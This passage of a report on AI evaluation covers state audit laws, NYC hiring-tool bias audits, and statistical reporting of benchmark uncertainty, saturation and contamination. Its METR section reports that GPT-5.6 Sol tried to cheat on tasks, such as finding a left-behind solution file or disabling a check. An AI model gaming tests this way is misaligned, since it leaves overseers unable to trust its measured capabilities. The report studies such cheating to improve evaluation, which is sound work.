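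Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The public records law does not give outsiders access to any unredacted copy the state holds. The section sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well into 2028 or later. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

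The Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed its framework and the reporting rules. The auditor doesn't have to run the model or repeat any tests. If a framework promised a biology test of 30 questions, and the company ran it and reported the score honestly, the auditor could find full compliance even if 30 questions were too few to support the company's conclusion.

### Audits that nobody has to commission

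California passed two more laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only people on a state register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A benchmark test of a model's chemistry knowledge would not normally fit that definition.

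Some of the disclosures AB 1405 requires would improve any evaluation report. Besides the scope, results and supporting documents, the auditor must describe the audit's limitations, including any matters within scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration after notice and a chance to correct the fault, and the state can refer them to the Attorney General.

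The second law, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Each year, a designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found about any model.

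Developers may still have a reason to hire one, because SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A good audit could help the company's defence, but a report full of unresolved faults might help the person suing.

At the federal level, there are only voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the pledges cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that never hires an auditor faces no penalty under it. Illinois will make similar commitments enforceable for large frontier developers in 2028. The Illinois law allows developers to comply through a federal law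 or guidance document instead, if it requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports.

### A law that prescribes the number

Unlike these laws, New York City's Local Law 144 specifies which figure a report must contain. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion decisions, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer doesn't have to send the summary to the city. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

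The central figure in the summary is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, it is the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. (For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.) Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 400 women and 125 of 500 men. The rates are 20% and 25%, so the impact ratio for women is

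0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

A ratio of 0.80 exactly meets the threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978 that treats a lower ratio as possible evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.50 would have met its duty to publish, although it might still face a discrimination claim.

Neither the law nor the city's rules ask for the uncertainty of the ratio. It can be large. The usual approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

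√(0.80/80 + 0.75/125) ≈ 0.126,

where each term is the share of a group that the tool rejected divided by the number it selected. The resulting 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.62 to 1.03. The same data are thus compatible with a serious disadvantage for women and with none. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.87.

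Small groups make the problem worse. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 900 people, a group of 20 is just above that cutoff. If the tool selects four of the 20, and the highest selection rate for any group is 25%, the ratio is 0.80. Selecting one more person from the group would raise it to 1.00.

The city's rules require employers to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so readers can calculate a confidence interval themselves. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of results, so a developer could leave out the number of items and the number of runs. A regulator that did not want to prescribe a statistical method could still require the counts, as the city does.

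### Duties by law

The table covers the instruments that place duties on developers or employers. The Code's entries apply only to companies that signed it.

| Instrument | Evaluate | Report to an authority | Publish | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Test documentation on request; serious incidents | No test results | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
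| EU Code of Practice | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Model Report by market release | Summary, where necessary for systemic risk | No | Fines only under the Act |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework promises | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents | Transparency report at release | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As the developer's framework promises | Disclosure statement; incidents | Transparency report at release | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
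| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | As the developer's framework promises, from 2028 | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents; redacted audit report | Transparency report; redacted audit report | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit | No | Impact ratios, rates and counts | Yes, the bias audit | $500, then $1,500, counted daily |

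## Reporting statistical uncertainty

If a report gives its counts, as New York City requires for hiring tools, readers can calculate a confidence interval themselves. The voluntary standards expect the evaluator to do it, which is sensible because the evaluator knows things the counts don't show, such as whether some questions were near-copies of others. But an instruction to include an interval is incomplete, because two honest evaluators can report very different intervals from the same data. Each has to choose a calculation method, a confidence level and a source of variation, meaning what would differ if somebody repeated the test (the questions, the model's answers to the same questions, or the set-up).

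### What the standards settle and leave open

NIST gives the most detail on the sources of variation. According to Princeton University's comment, the AI 800-2 draft identifies two sources that add together: differences in the model's answers to the same item, and the choice of items. NIST also warns that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, although both can change the result. For general theory, the draft draws on an older NIST guide to measurement uncertainty, Technical Note 1900.

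The NAAIMES guide has one sentence on reporting uncertainty, which recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals). It doesn't specify which method or level to use, or which source of uncertainty to report. Someone looking for reporting advice could easily miss the sentence because it is the first entry in a list of common problems to debug, next to models that cheat and servers that run a degraded version of a model. The guide is more helpful on running the test. It recommends several attempts per item and, where possible, a power analysis, which estimates in advance how many items the evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size.

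ISED proposes that "almost all evaluations" include confidence intervals, but doesn't explain which ones may omit them. It says the intervals should show what scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. Its worked example uses a 95% level, but ISED doesn't require that level or specify a method for calculating the intervals.

In STREAM, an interval would go under the criteria for the model's results. Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but leaves the choice of statistics to signatories. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) may help them, since it collects practices, from test design to documentation, that could promote these three qualities.

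Few people dispute that reports should state their uncertainty. When Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, statistical validity and uncertainty were among the most common themes. Choosing a method is harder. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) points out that the NIST and Canadian proposals leave evaluators to choose their own methods, and that more concrete advice tends to assume a large benchmark.

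### The choice of items

Much current practice comes from Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). In its summary of the paper, Anthropic encourages researchers to report the standard error with each score, and calculates the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 83 right answers out of 100, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the interval is 83% ± 7.4 points, or about 76% to 90%.

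The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results roughly follows this curve. The approximation is poor when there are few items or the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 29 of 30 questions correctly, the standard error is 3.3 points and the formula gives an interval of 90% to 103%.

The normal approximation can produce an interval that extends above 100%, but a less obvious fault is that the interval is often too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues against using the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because it usually greatly understates the uncertainty.

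The Wilson interval uses the same data and is better suited to small tests. It contains every true rate at which the observed score would not be surprising. The formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of right answers, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% level. For 83 out of 100 the result is 74.5% to 89.1%, which fits ISED's range of 74% to 89%. The interval reaches further below 83% than above it, because chance error is larger for a model with a true rate of 75% than for one with a true rate of 90%. For 29 out of 30, the Wilson interval is 83% to 99%.

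Arawjo tested many methods on simulated data and on samples from real benchmark results, and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items. Below 15 items, Arawjo's software prints no statistics. On tests with fewer than 100 items, most intervals from the bootstrap, the resampling method that Mitchell and colleagues used in their sample model card, were too narrow. In the extreme case where a model answers all 30 questions correctly, every redraw of those answers also scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval is a single point, while the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%.

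Safety tests often end with a perfect score. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to make a model reveal a password, and the model never does. The observed failure rate is zero and so is its standard error, but a model that fails occasionally could have produced the same result. To find an upper limit, the evaluator looks for the failure rate r at which a run of 300 attempts without a failure would have had only a 5% chance:

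(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.01.

The test result is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. (A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of runs.) At a 1% failure rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting the password. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The report should also identify the limit as one-sided, because the upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval would be 1.2%.

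### Repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. The job-search company Indeed (2026) attributes the rest to hardware, batching (processing several requests together) and the behaviour of the provider's interface. The company adds that the variation in a model's outputs can exceed the variation from the choice of data. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that a model's score can therefore change from one run to the next by more than the published gap between two models.

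Whether more runs help depends on where a model's errors come from. For right-or-wrong items, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). It has one part between items, b, because some items are harder than others, and one part within items, w, because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same item. With n items and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√((b + w/K) / n).

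If a model scores 70% on 100 items, the variance between items (b) and the variance between runs on the same item (w) add up to 0.21. With one run per item, the standard error is 4.6 points, whatever the sizes of b and w. If b and w are equal, five runs per item reduce it to 3.5 points, but further runs can't reduce it below 3.2 without more items. If the model fails on the same 30 items every time, w is zero and repeated runs don't reduce the standard error.

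Evaluators who run the same items several times can misstate the uncertainty in two ways. Some count five runs of 100 items as 500 separate results. For a score of 70%, the formula for a proportion then gives a standard error of 2.0 points, which is correct only if every item is equally hard for the model. Others report the spread of the overall score across the five runs as the whole uncertainty. If the model always fails the same 30 items and passes the rest, that spread is zero, although a different 100 items could easily have given a score of 65% or 75%.

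Real benchmarks contain both kinds of variation. NIST examined two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", models solve word problems about small tables, and in "Formal Fallacies" they judge whether arguments are logically valid. On "Penguins in a Table", the models answered each question more consistently across repeated runs, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore narrow the interval more for "Formal Fallacies", and extra questions would narrow it more for "Penguins in a Table".

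### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

An uncertainty interval should include the variation between questions only if the claim extends beyond those questions. In the NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been included.

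For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so b drops out of the formula and the standard error is √(w/(nK)). In the example with equal b and w and five runs, it is 1.4 points. The same 500 answers give a 95% interval of 67% to 73% for benchmark accuracy and 63% to 77% for generalized accuracy. Both intervals are correct, but the second is more than twice as wide, so evaluators have to state which quantity they are estimating.

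Most readers want to know a model's generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy suits narrower purposes, such as checking whether an update has changed a model's results on a fixed set of tasks. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and the simple formula for a proportion gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

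Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each item has a difficulty. The chance p of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

An AI model with an ability of 1.5 would have an 82% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance for an item of difficulty 2. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread, which represents the larger class of questions the benchmark's items came from.

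The researchers applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST displays, all the methods gave similar scores. For generalized accuracy, the simple average had the widest intervals, averaging over repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

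The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and the narrower interval may be misleading if one of them is false, for example if the difficulties don't follow the assumed curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST wants them to disclose the ones they make. Arawjo considers mixed models hard to fit to small test sets. Someone with 40 items and one run of each is probably better off with a Wilson interval, while an institute that has tested dozens of models on the same benchmark has more to gain from a mixed model.

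A mixed model also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. These estimates can help identify questions that need checking.

### Related items

The formula for a proportion and the Wilson interval both assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. If a model misreads the passage, it may get them all wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five about different passages.

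Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each item's score and adds up the results within each group. The standard error is then

√(sum of the squared group totals) / n.

When all groups contain m items, a quicker approximation is the ordinary standard error multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If the 100 questions consist of five about each of 20 passages and ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is √3, or about 1.7, and the standard error rises from 3.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The interval for a score of 83% is then roughly 70% to 96%, about as wide as it would be for 33 unrelated questions.

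Repeated runs of one item also form a group. In the password test, the evaluator might have run each of 30 prompts ten times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the prompt, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 10% instead of 1%. A reader who knows only that 300 runs produced no failures cannot tell which limit applies.

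A mixed model can also account for the dependence between repeated answers to the same prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI models the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions. They gave each prompt its own baseline in the statistical model, so that repeated answers to it did not count as independent evidence.

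### Comparing two models

ISED was right to be cautious about scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, but overlap between two intervals is not a test of whether the scores differ. On 1,000 items, the normal formula gives intervals of 80.7% to 85.3% for a score of 83% and 84.9% to 89.1% for a score of 87%. These overlap slightly. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference is

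√(1.19² + 1.06²) ≈ 1.59 points,

and the 95% interval for the difference is 4.0 ± 3.1, or 0.9 to 7.1 points. Zero lies outside it, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the lead. For the true scores to be equal, the weaker model would have to have been unlucky and the stronger one lucky by a fair amount at the same time, which happens less often than either on its own. Comparing the ends of the two intervals ignores this.

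Charts can also make a difference between models look more certain than it is. Many show error bars of one standard error either side of the score, which is only about a 68% confidence interval. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* presents a chart in which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar does not overlap the others, and explains that this conclusion is wrong. Suppose two models score 84.5% and 87.0% on 1,000 items each. Bars of one standard error would not overlap, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.6 to 5.6 points, includes zero. Charts therefore need a label defining their error bars.

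Usually both models have answered the same items, so the evaluator can compare them item by item. Items that both models got right, or both got wrong, do not favour either. Suppose that, of the 1,000 items, only the stronger model got 90 right and only the weaker model got another 50 right. The lead is still four points, but its standard error is now

√(90 + 50 − 40²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.

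The 95% interval is 1.7 to 6.3 points, about a quarter narrower than before. This paired comparison requires no extra testing, but it requires the results for each item. Readers cannot do it with only the overall scores from two system cards, which is a good reason for evaluators to consider publishing item-level results, as NIST suggests.

For small tests, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price version of the paired interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and two to the number of items before applying the formula. In Arawjo's simulations, it had better worst-case accuracy than a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed. If a test has 100 items, including nine that only the higher-scoring model got right and five that only the other model did, the interval runs from −3.7 to 11.6 points. Because this includes zero, the four-point lead could be luck, as ISED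 warned.

Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. At the rates in the 1,000-item example, an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point lead requires about 1,250 items per model with separate question sets, but about 680 with a shared set.

The more comparisons a report contains, the more likely at least one will show an apparent difference by chance. Arawjo gives the example of eight models tested with five prompts each, for 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. Even if no real differences existed, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 39 apparent ones on average. A company could then pick the pair with the most impressive difference and report only that comparison, although the difference was due to chance and therefore worthless as evidence.

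The usual remedy is to widen the intervals. Five models make ten pairs, and the Šidák method raises the level of each interval from 95% to about 99.5%, so that all ten should be correct together about 95% of the time. The unpaired interval for the four-point lead would then be −0.5 to 8.5 points, which includes zero, while the paired interval would be 0.7 to 7.3. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* uses a different correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass the test. It applies the correction to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory, so readers know which results to treat as leads for further work.

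### Prompts, harness and scoring rules

An interval can reflect only what varied during the test. If the evaluator used only one wording of the prompt, the data don't show how the model would have done with another. The Princeton researchers found that AI agents often handled technical faults well, such as a request that timed out, but could fail when someone merely rephrased an instruction. They recommend deliberately varying the wording, data format and technical conditions, and reporting how much the results change.

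Suppose three reasonable wordings of a prompt give scores of 79%, 83% and 86% on the same 1,000 items. That seven-point spread is wider than the 95% interval for any one of the scores. Three wordings are too few to estimate the variation between prompts well, but the evaluator can at least report all three scores. Reporting only the 86%, with an interval of about two points either side, would hide the largest source of uncertainty in the test.

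The rule for scoring answers can matter even more, as can errors by an automated judge, and these intervals account for neither. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some of the tasks. According to NAAIMES, cheating in such tests can include finding a solution file left in the test environment or disabling a check that the model's work would fail. METR calculated the horizon under three different rules for counting the cheating attempts.

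| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond METR's reliable range |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours describes the chance error under METR's standard rule, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. More tasks of the same kind could narrow the interval, but they would not settle how to count an attempt to cheat.

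Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That made the estimate highly uncertain, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The discarded attempts may also have come from the tasks that were hardest to complete honestly, in which case the remaining attempts would make the model look more capable than it is.

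METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but publishing all of them showed readers how much the result depended on the scoring rule. Publishing only "11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours)" would have been accurate but would have left most readers far too confident in the result. When a defensible alternative rule moves the result outside the reported interval, a report should give both results.

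### The minimum to print

Readers can't work out what an interval means from its two end points. Next to each main score, a report should print at least:

- the number of items, and the number of groups if some items are related
- the number of runs per item, and how the evaluator combined them
- the method, such as a Wilson interval, clustered standard errors or a mixed model
- the confidence level, and whether a limit is one-sided
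- what the interval allows to vary, and which parts of the set-up stayed fixed.

If the report compares models, it also needs to give the interval for the difference between their scores, whether the models answered the same items, and how many comparisons the evaluator made.

For a simple test, two sentences are enough to report the uncertainty: "The model answered 83 of 100 unrelated items correctly, with one run per item (95% Wilson interval: 74% to 89%). The interval accounts for the choice of items and variation between runs, but not for variation between prompts or harnesses, because we used only one of each."

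## Reporting saturated, leaked and faulty benchmarks

A score can be uninformative even when its confidence interval is narrow. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval is 93.5% to 96.2%. Yet every other leading model may also have scored about 95%, the model may have seen the questions in training, or the answer key may contain so many errors that a model giving correct answers could not score much higher. The interval doesn't reflect any of these problems, so a report has to address them separately.

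### Scores that cluster at the top

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are close to the highest possible and differ by no more than chance error could explain. If the scores are similar but far below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, if five models all score about 30% on a hard mathematics test, a new kind of model could still score higher.

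To measure saturation, the researchers take the gap between the best score on a leaderboard and the fifth best, and divide it by its standard error to get a ratio, R. The saturation index is

exp(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance error and close to 0 when it is large. They calculated it for 60 text benchmarks, chosen largely from developers' technical reports. For 29 of them the index was 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high.

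That count depends heavily on one assumption. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root when they calculate the standard error, so that the size of a benchmark does not dominate the result. A benchmark of 1,000 items then counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth best 93%, the index is 0.89 (high saturation) with the square root but 0.03 (low) with the full 1,000 items. The index is probably more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. It also has no term for the ceiling, so a stagnated benchmark can get the same value as a saturated one.

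Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those from the past two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation indexes. This follows partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and a larger R, but large benchmarks do separate models of similar ability better.

If a benchmark's items are sound and cover the task well, saturation may mean that models have learned to do the task. A buyer who needs only that task can then pick the cheapest of those models. It is still a mistake to use the saturated scores to rank them.

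### Leaked items

Contamination raises a score without a matching gain in ability. The extreme case is training a model directly on the test questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration that this gives nearly perfect accuracy. Milder cases are harder to spot. NAAIMES warns that training on a benchmark's format, and not only on its contents, may raise a model's score above what it would get on unseen data. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to switch off access unless the task needs it. A report should say whether they did.

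ISED recommends held-out questions as a control, which an outsider can run without seeing the training data. But a small held-out set can miss a substantial leak. Suppose a model scores 90% on 400 public questions and 84% on 100 hidden ones of equal difficulty. The six-point gap has a 95% interval from −1.8 to 13.8 points, which is compatible with no leak at all and also with a leak that added more than ten points to the public score. A reader learns much more from the gap and its interval than from the statement "We found no significant evidence of contamination", which would be true but nearly worthless.

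### Faulty items

Suppose the answer key is wrong for five of 100 questions, so a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. If Model A scores 95% and Model B scores 94%, the obvious reading is that A correctly answered all 95 questions with valid keys and B correctly answered 94 of them.

But a model can also earn a mark on a faulty question if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. It may have guessed, made the same mistake as the question's author, or memorised the key. If A did this on all five faulty questions, it answered only 90 of the 95 sound ones correctly. A's accuracy on the sound questions could therefore be anywhere from 94.7% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 93.7% to 98.9%. These ranges mostly overlap, even before allowing for chance error, so A's lead is almost no evidence that it is the better model.

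A bigger benchmark with the same share of faults would make this worse by making the lead look more certain. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval for A's lead is about 0.4 to 1.6 points, which excludes zero. But the lead amounts to 100 answers, and the answer key is wrong for 500 questions.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare their models. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

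OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But it does mean that at least 82 or so of the 500 problems, about 16%, had flawed tests. If those tests rejected every solution a model worked out for itself, the ceiling would be no higher than 84%. A model that remembered the published solution might still pass, because its code would take the form the tests required. A score well above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect a leak.

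Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, became saturated in little more than a year. When Epoch, a research institute, launched the tier in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after addressing errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

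When the best models scored 5%, it was hard to tell a faulty problem from a difficult one. Faults start to distort comparisons as models approach the maximum score, so the problems are best checked before then. Scores on the original problems are also not comparable with scores on the corrected version, so a report that says only "FrontierMath Tier 4" omits the version, which the reader needs. Forty-three problems are also too few to separate very strong models. A single wrong answer lowers the score by 2.3 points, and the interval for a model that makes one mistake runs from about 88% to almost 100%.

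### Tests that no longer rule out danger

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous task, it probably can't help much with the task. Once a model answers them all, the benchmark no longer supports this argument, but the perfect score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the real task may require much more.

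*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers and researchers built harder tests, which for a time kept benchmark scores usable as a concrete upper limit on what AI could do. By early 2026 setting such a limit had become harder, and the essay gives METR's time-horizon tasks as an example of a set that models were saturating.

Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If a model completed four of those five, its true success rate on such long tasks could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is an honest way to report a result at the edge of what a test can measure, but it is only a lower limit and doesn't show whether the model could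 complete a month-long project. The safety argument depends on an upper limit.

When a company is advertising a model, a leak makes the model look better than it is, and a faulty answer key makes it look worse. In a test of dangerous abilities, a faulty item makes the model look safer than it is. For example, if broken grading rejects every solution to a fifth of the hacking tasks, a model that can do 75% of the tasks scores only 60%. A leak makes the model look more dangerous, which is usually the less harmful mistake, so an evaluator with little time should first check the tasks that the model failed.

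Once a test is saturated, evaluators need other evidence. They can write harder questions, but those may stay useful for only a year, as Tier 4 did. They can also run a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only, for example, internet search. This comes closer to the real concern, but it takes longer and requires volunteers.

Another option is to use tasks with no maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points to optimisation problems such as AlgoTune, which tests how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs. Even if a model beats a human result on such a task, it can still improve. These tasks are better for comparing models than for assessing safety, because a model might have got further with a better harness or a larger budget.

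A developer can also assume that the model has the ability instead of arguing that it doesn't. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. The case for release then depends on the safeguards, so tests of the safeguards become more important and the old capability scores less so.

### Choosing a benchmark and reporting its limits

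The standards deal with these problems at different stages. NAAIMES covers them under benchmark choice, which the first part of NIST's AI 800-2 draft also covers. NAAIMES tells evaluators of frontier models to pay special attention to saturation, check that the difficulty suits the purpose, inspect test items by hand where possible, and consider the risk of contamination. In a report that follows STREAM, information about faulty items would fit under the test's construction and grading.

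This advice is most useful to someone who can still choose which benchmark to use. Developers often reuse an old benchmark so that readers can compare a new model with its predecessor, and by then the benchmark may be saturated. ISED's approach works better in this case. ISED recommends reporting how far a model's result stands apart from other models' results or clusters with them, which evaluators can do for any benchmark, even a saturated one.

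Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want reports to state obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which a result expires. Their examples are substantial fine-tuning (further training of the model), changes to the system's components, and changes in how people use it. They consider such criteria particularly important for benchmarks because AI capabilities develop so quickly. None of the 20 evaluation reports they examined, published between 2023 and 2025, explicitly stated any.

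All of these examples involve a change to the tested system or its use, but a benchmark result can also lose its value while the system stays the same. If someone posts the answer key online in 2027, a score from 2026 remains a fair measure of the 2026 model, but readers can no longer compare it with the scores of models trained after the leak. An expiry condition is clearer if it names the use of the score that has to stop. Akhtar and colleagues similarly propose that benchmark makers set criteria in advance for revising or retiring a benchmark once its saturation index stays high.

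The table gives an example of each entry for an imaginary benchmark of 1,000 questions on which a model scored 94.8%.

| What to print | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | "Version 2, which corrected 31 questions. Scores on version 1 are not comparable." |
| Comparison models | "With the same harness, the five best models scored between 93% and 95%." |
| Item errors | "Experts checked 50 questions chosen at random and found three faulty, or 6% (95% interval: 2% to 16%)." |
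| Estimated ceiling | "About 94% (84% to 98%)." |
| Contamination check | "95% on 800 public questions and 94% on 200 hidden ones, a gap of 1 point (−2.6 to 4.6). The model had no internet access." |
| Expiry condition | "Do not apply this result to the model after further training, or use it to rank models that score above 90%." |

The ceiling is 100% minus the error rate, assuming a model with the right answer never matches a wrong key. The experts have to check a random sample, because checking only the questions that every model failed would find faults faster but greatly exaggerate the error rate. With 50 checked questions, the ceiling is still very uncertain, and the imaginary model may already have reached it. Readers can see this from the table but not from "94.8%" alone.

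### Hidden test data

Hiding the test items is the usual remedy for leaks, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public benchmarks in their study and the eight private ones, and concluded that secrecy does not prevent saturation. Eight benchmarks are very few to support that conclusion. If four of the eight were saturated, the confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks in general would run from 22% to 78%, which is consistent with secrecy having a large benefit or none. Secrecy is also mainly meant to prevent contamination, which their result does not address. A score of 95% on hidden questions is better evidence of ability than the same score on public ones, even if models reach it just as quickly.

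Keeping a benchmark private doesn't correct errors in its answer key, and it can make them last longer because outsiders can't look for them. The data holder should therefore commission a check of a random sample and publish the error rate, which doesn't reveal any of the questions.

In its road map for AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the dataset, task, metric, score and measures of uncertainty. This would give readers much of what they need to judge whether scores cluster. But AITE launched in July 2026 with only three tests and one model's results, and NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the first of the programme's four phases. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

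So far AITE can help very few reports, because its first tasks are in fields such as quantum science and genomics, and none could replace a saturated test of hacking or general reasoning. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page also warns against expecting results on AITE tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

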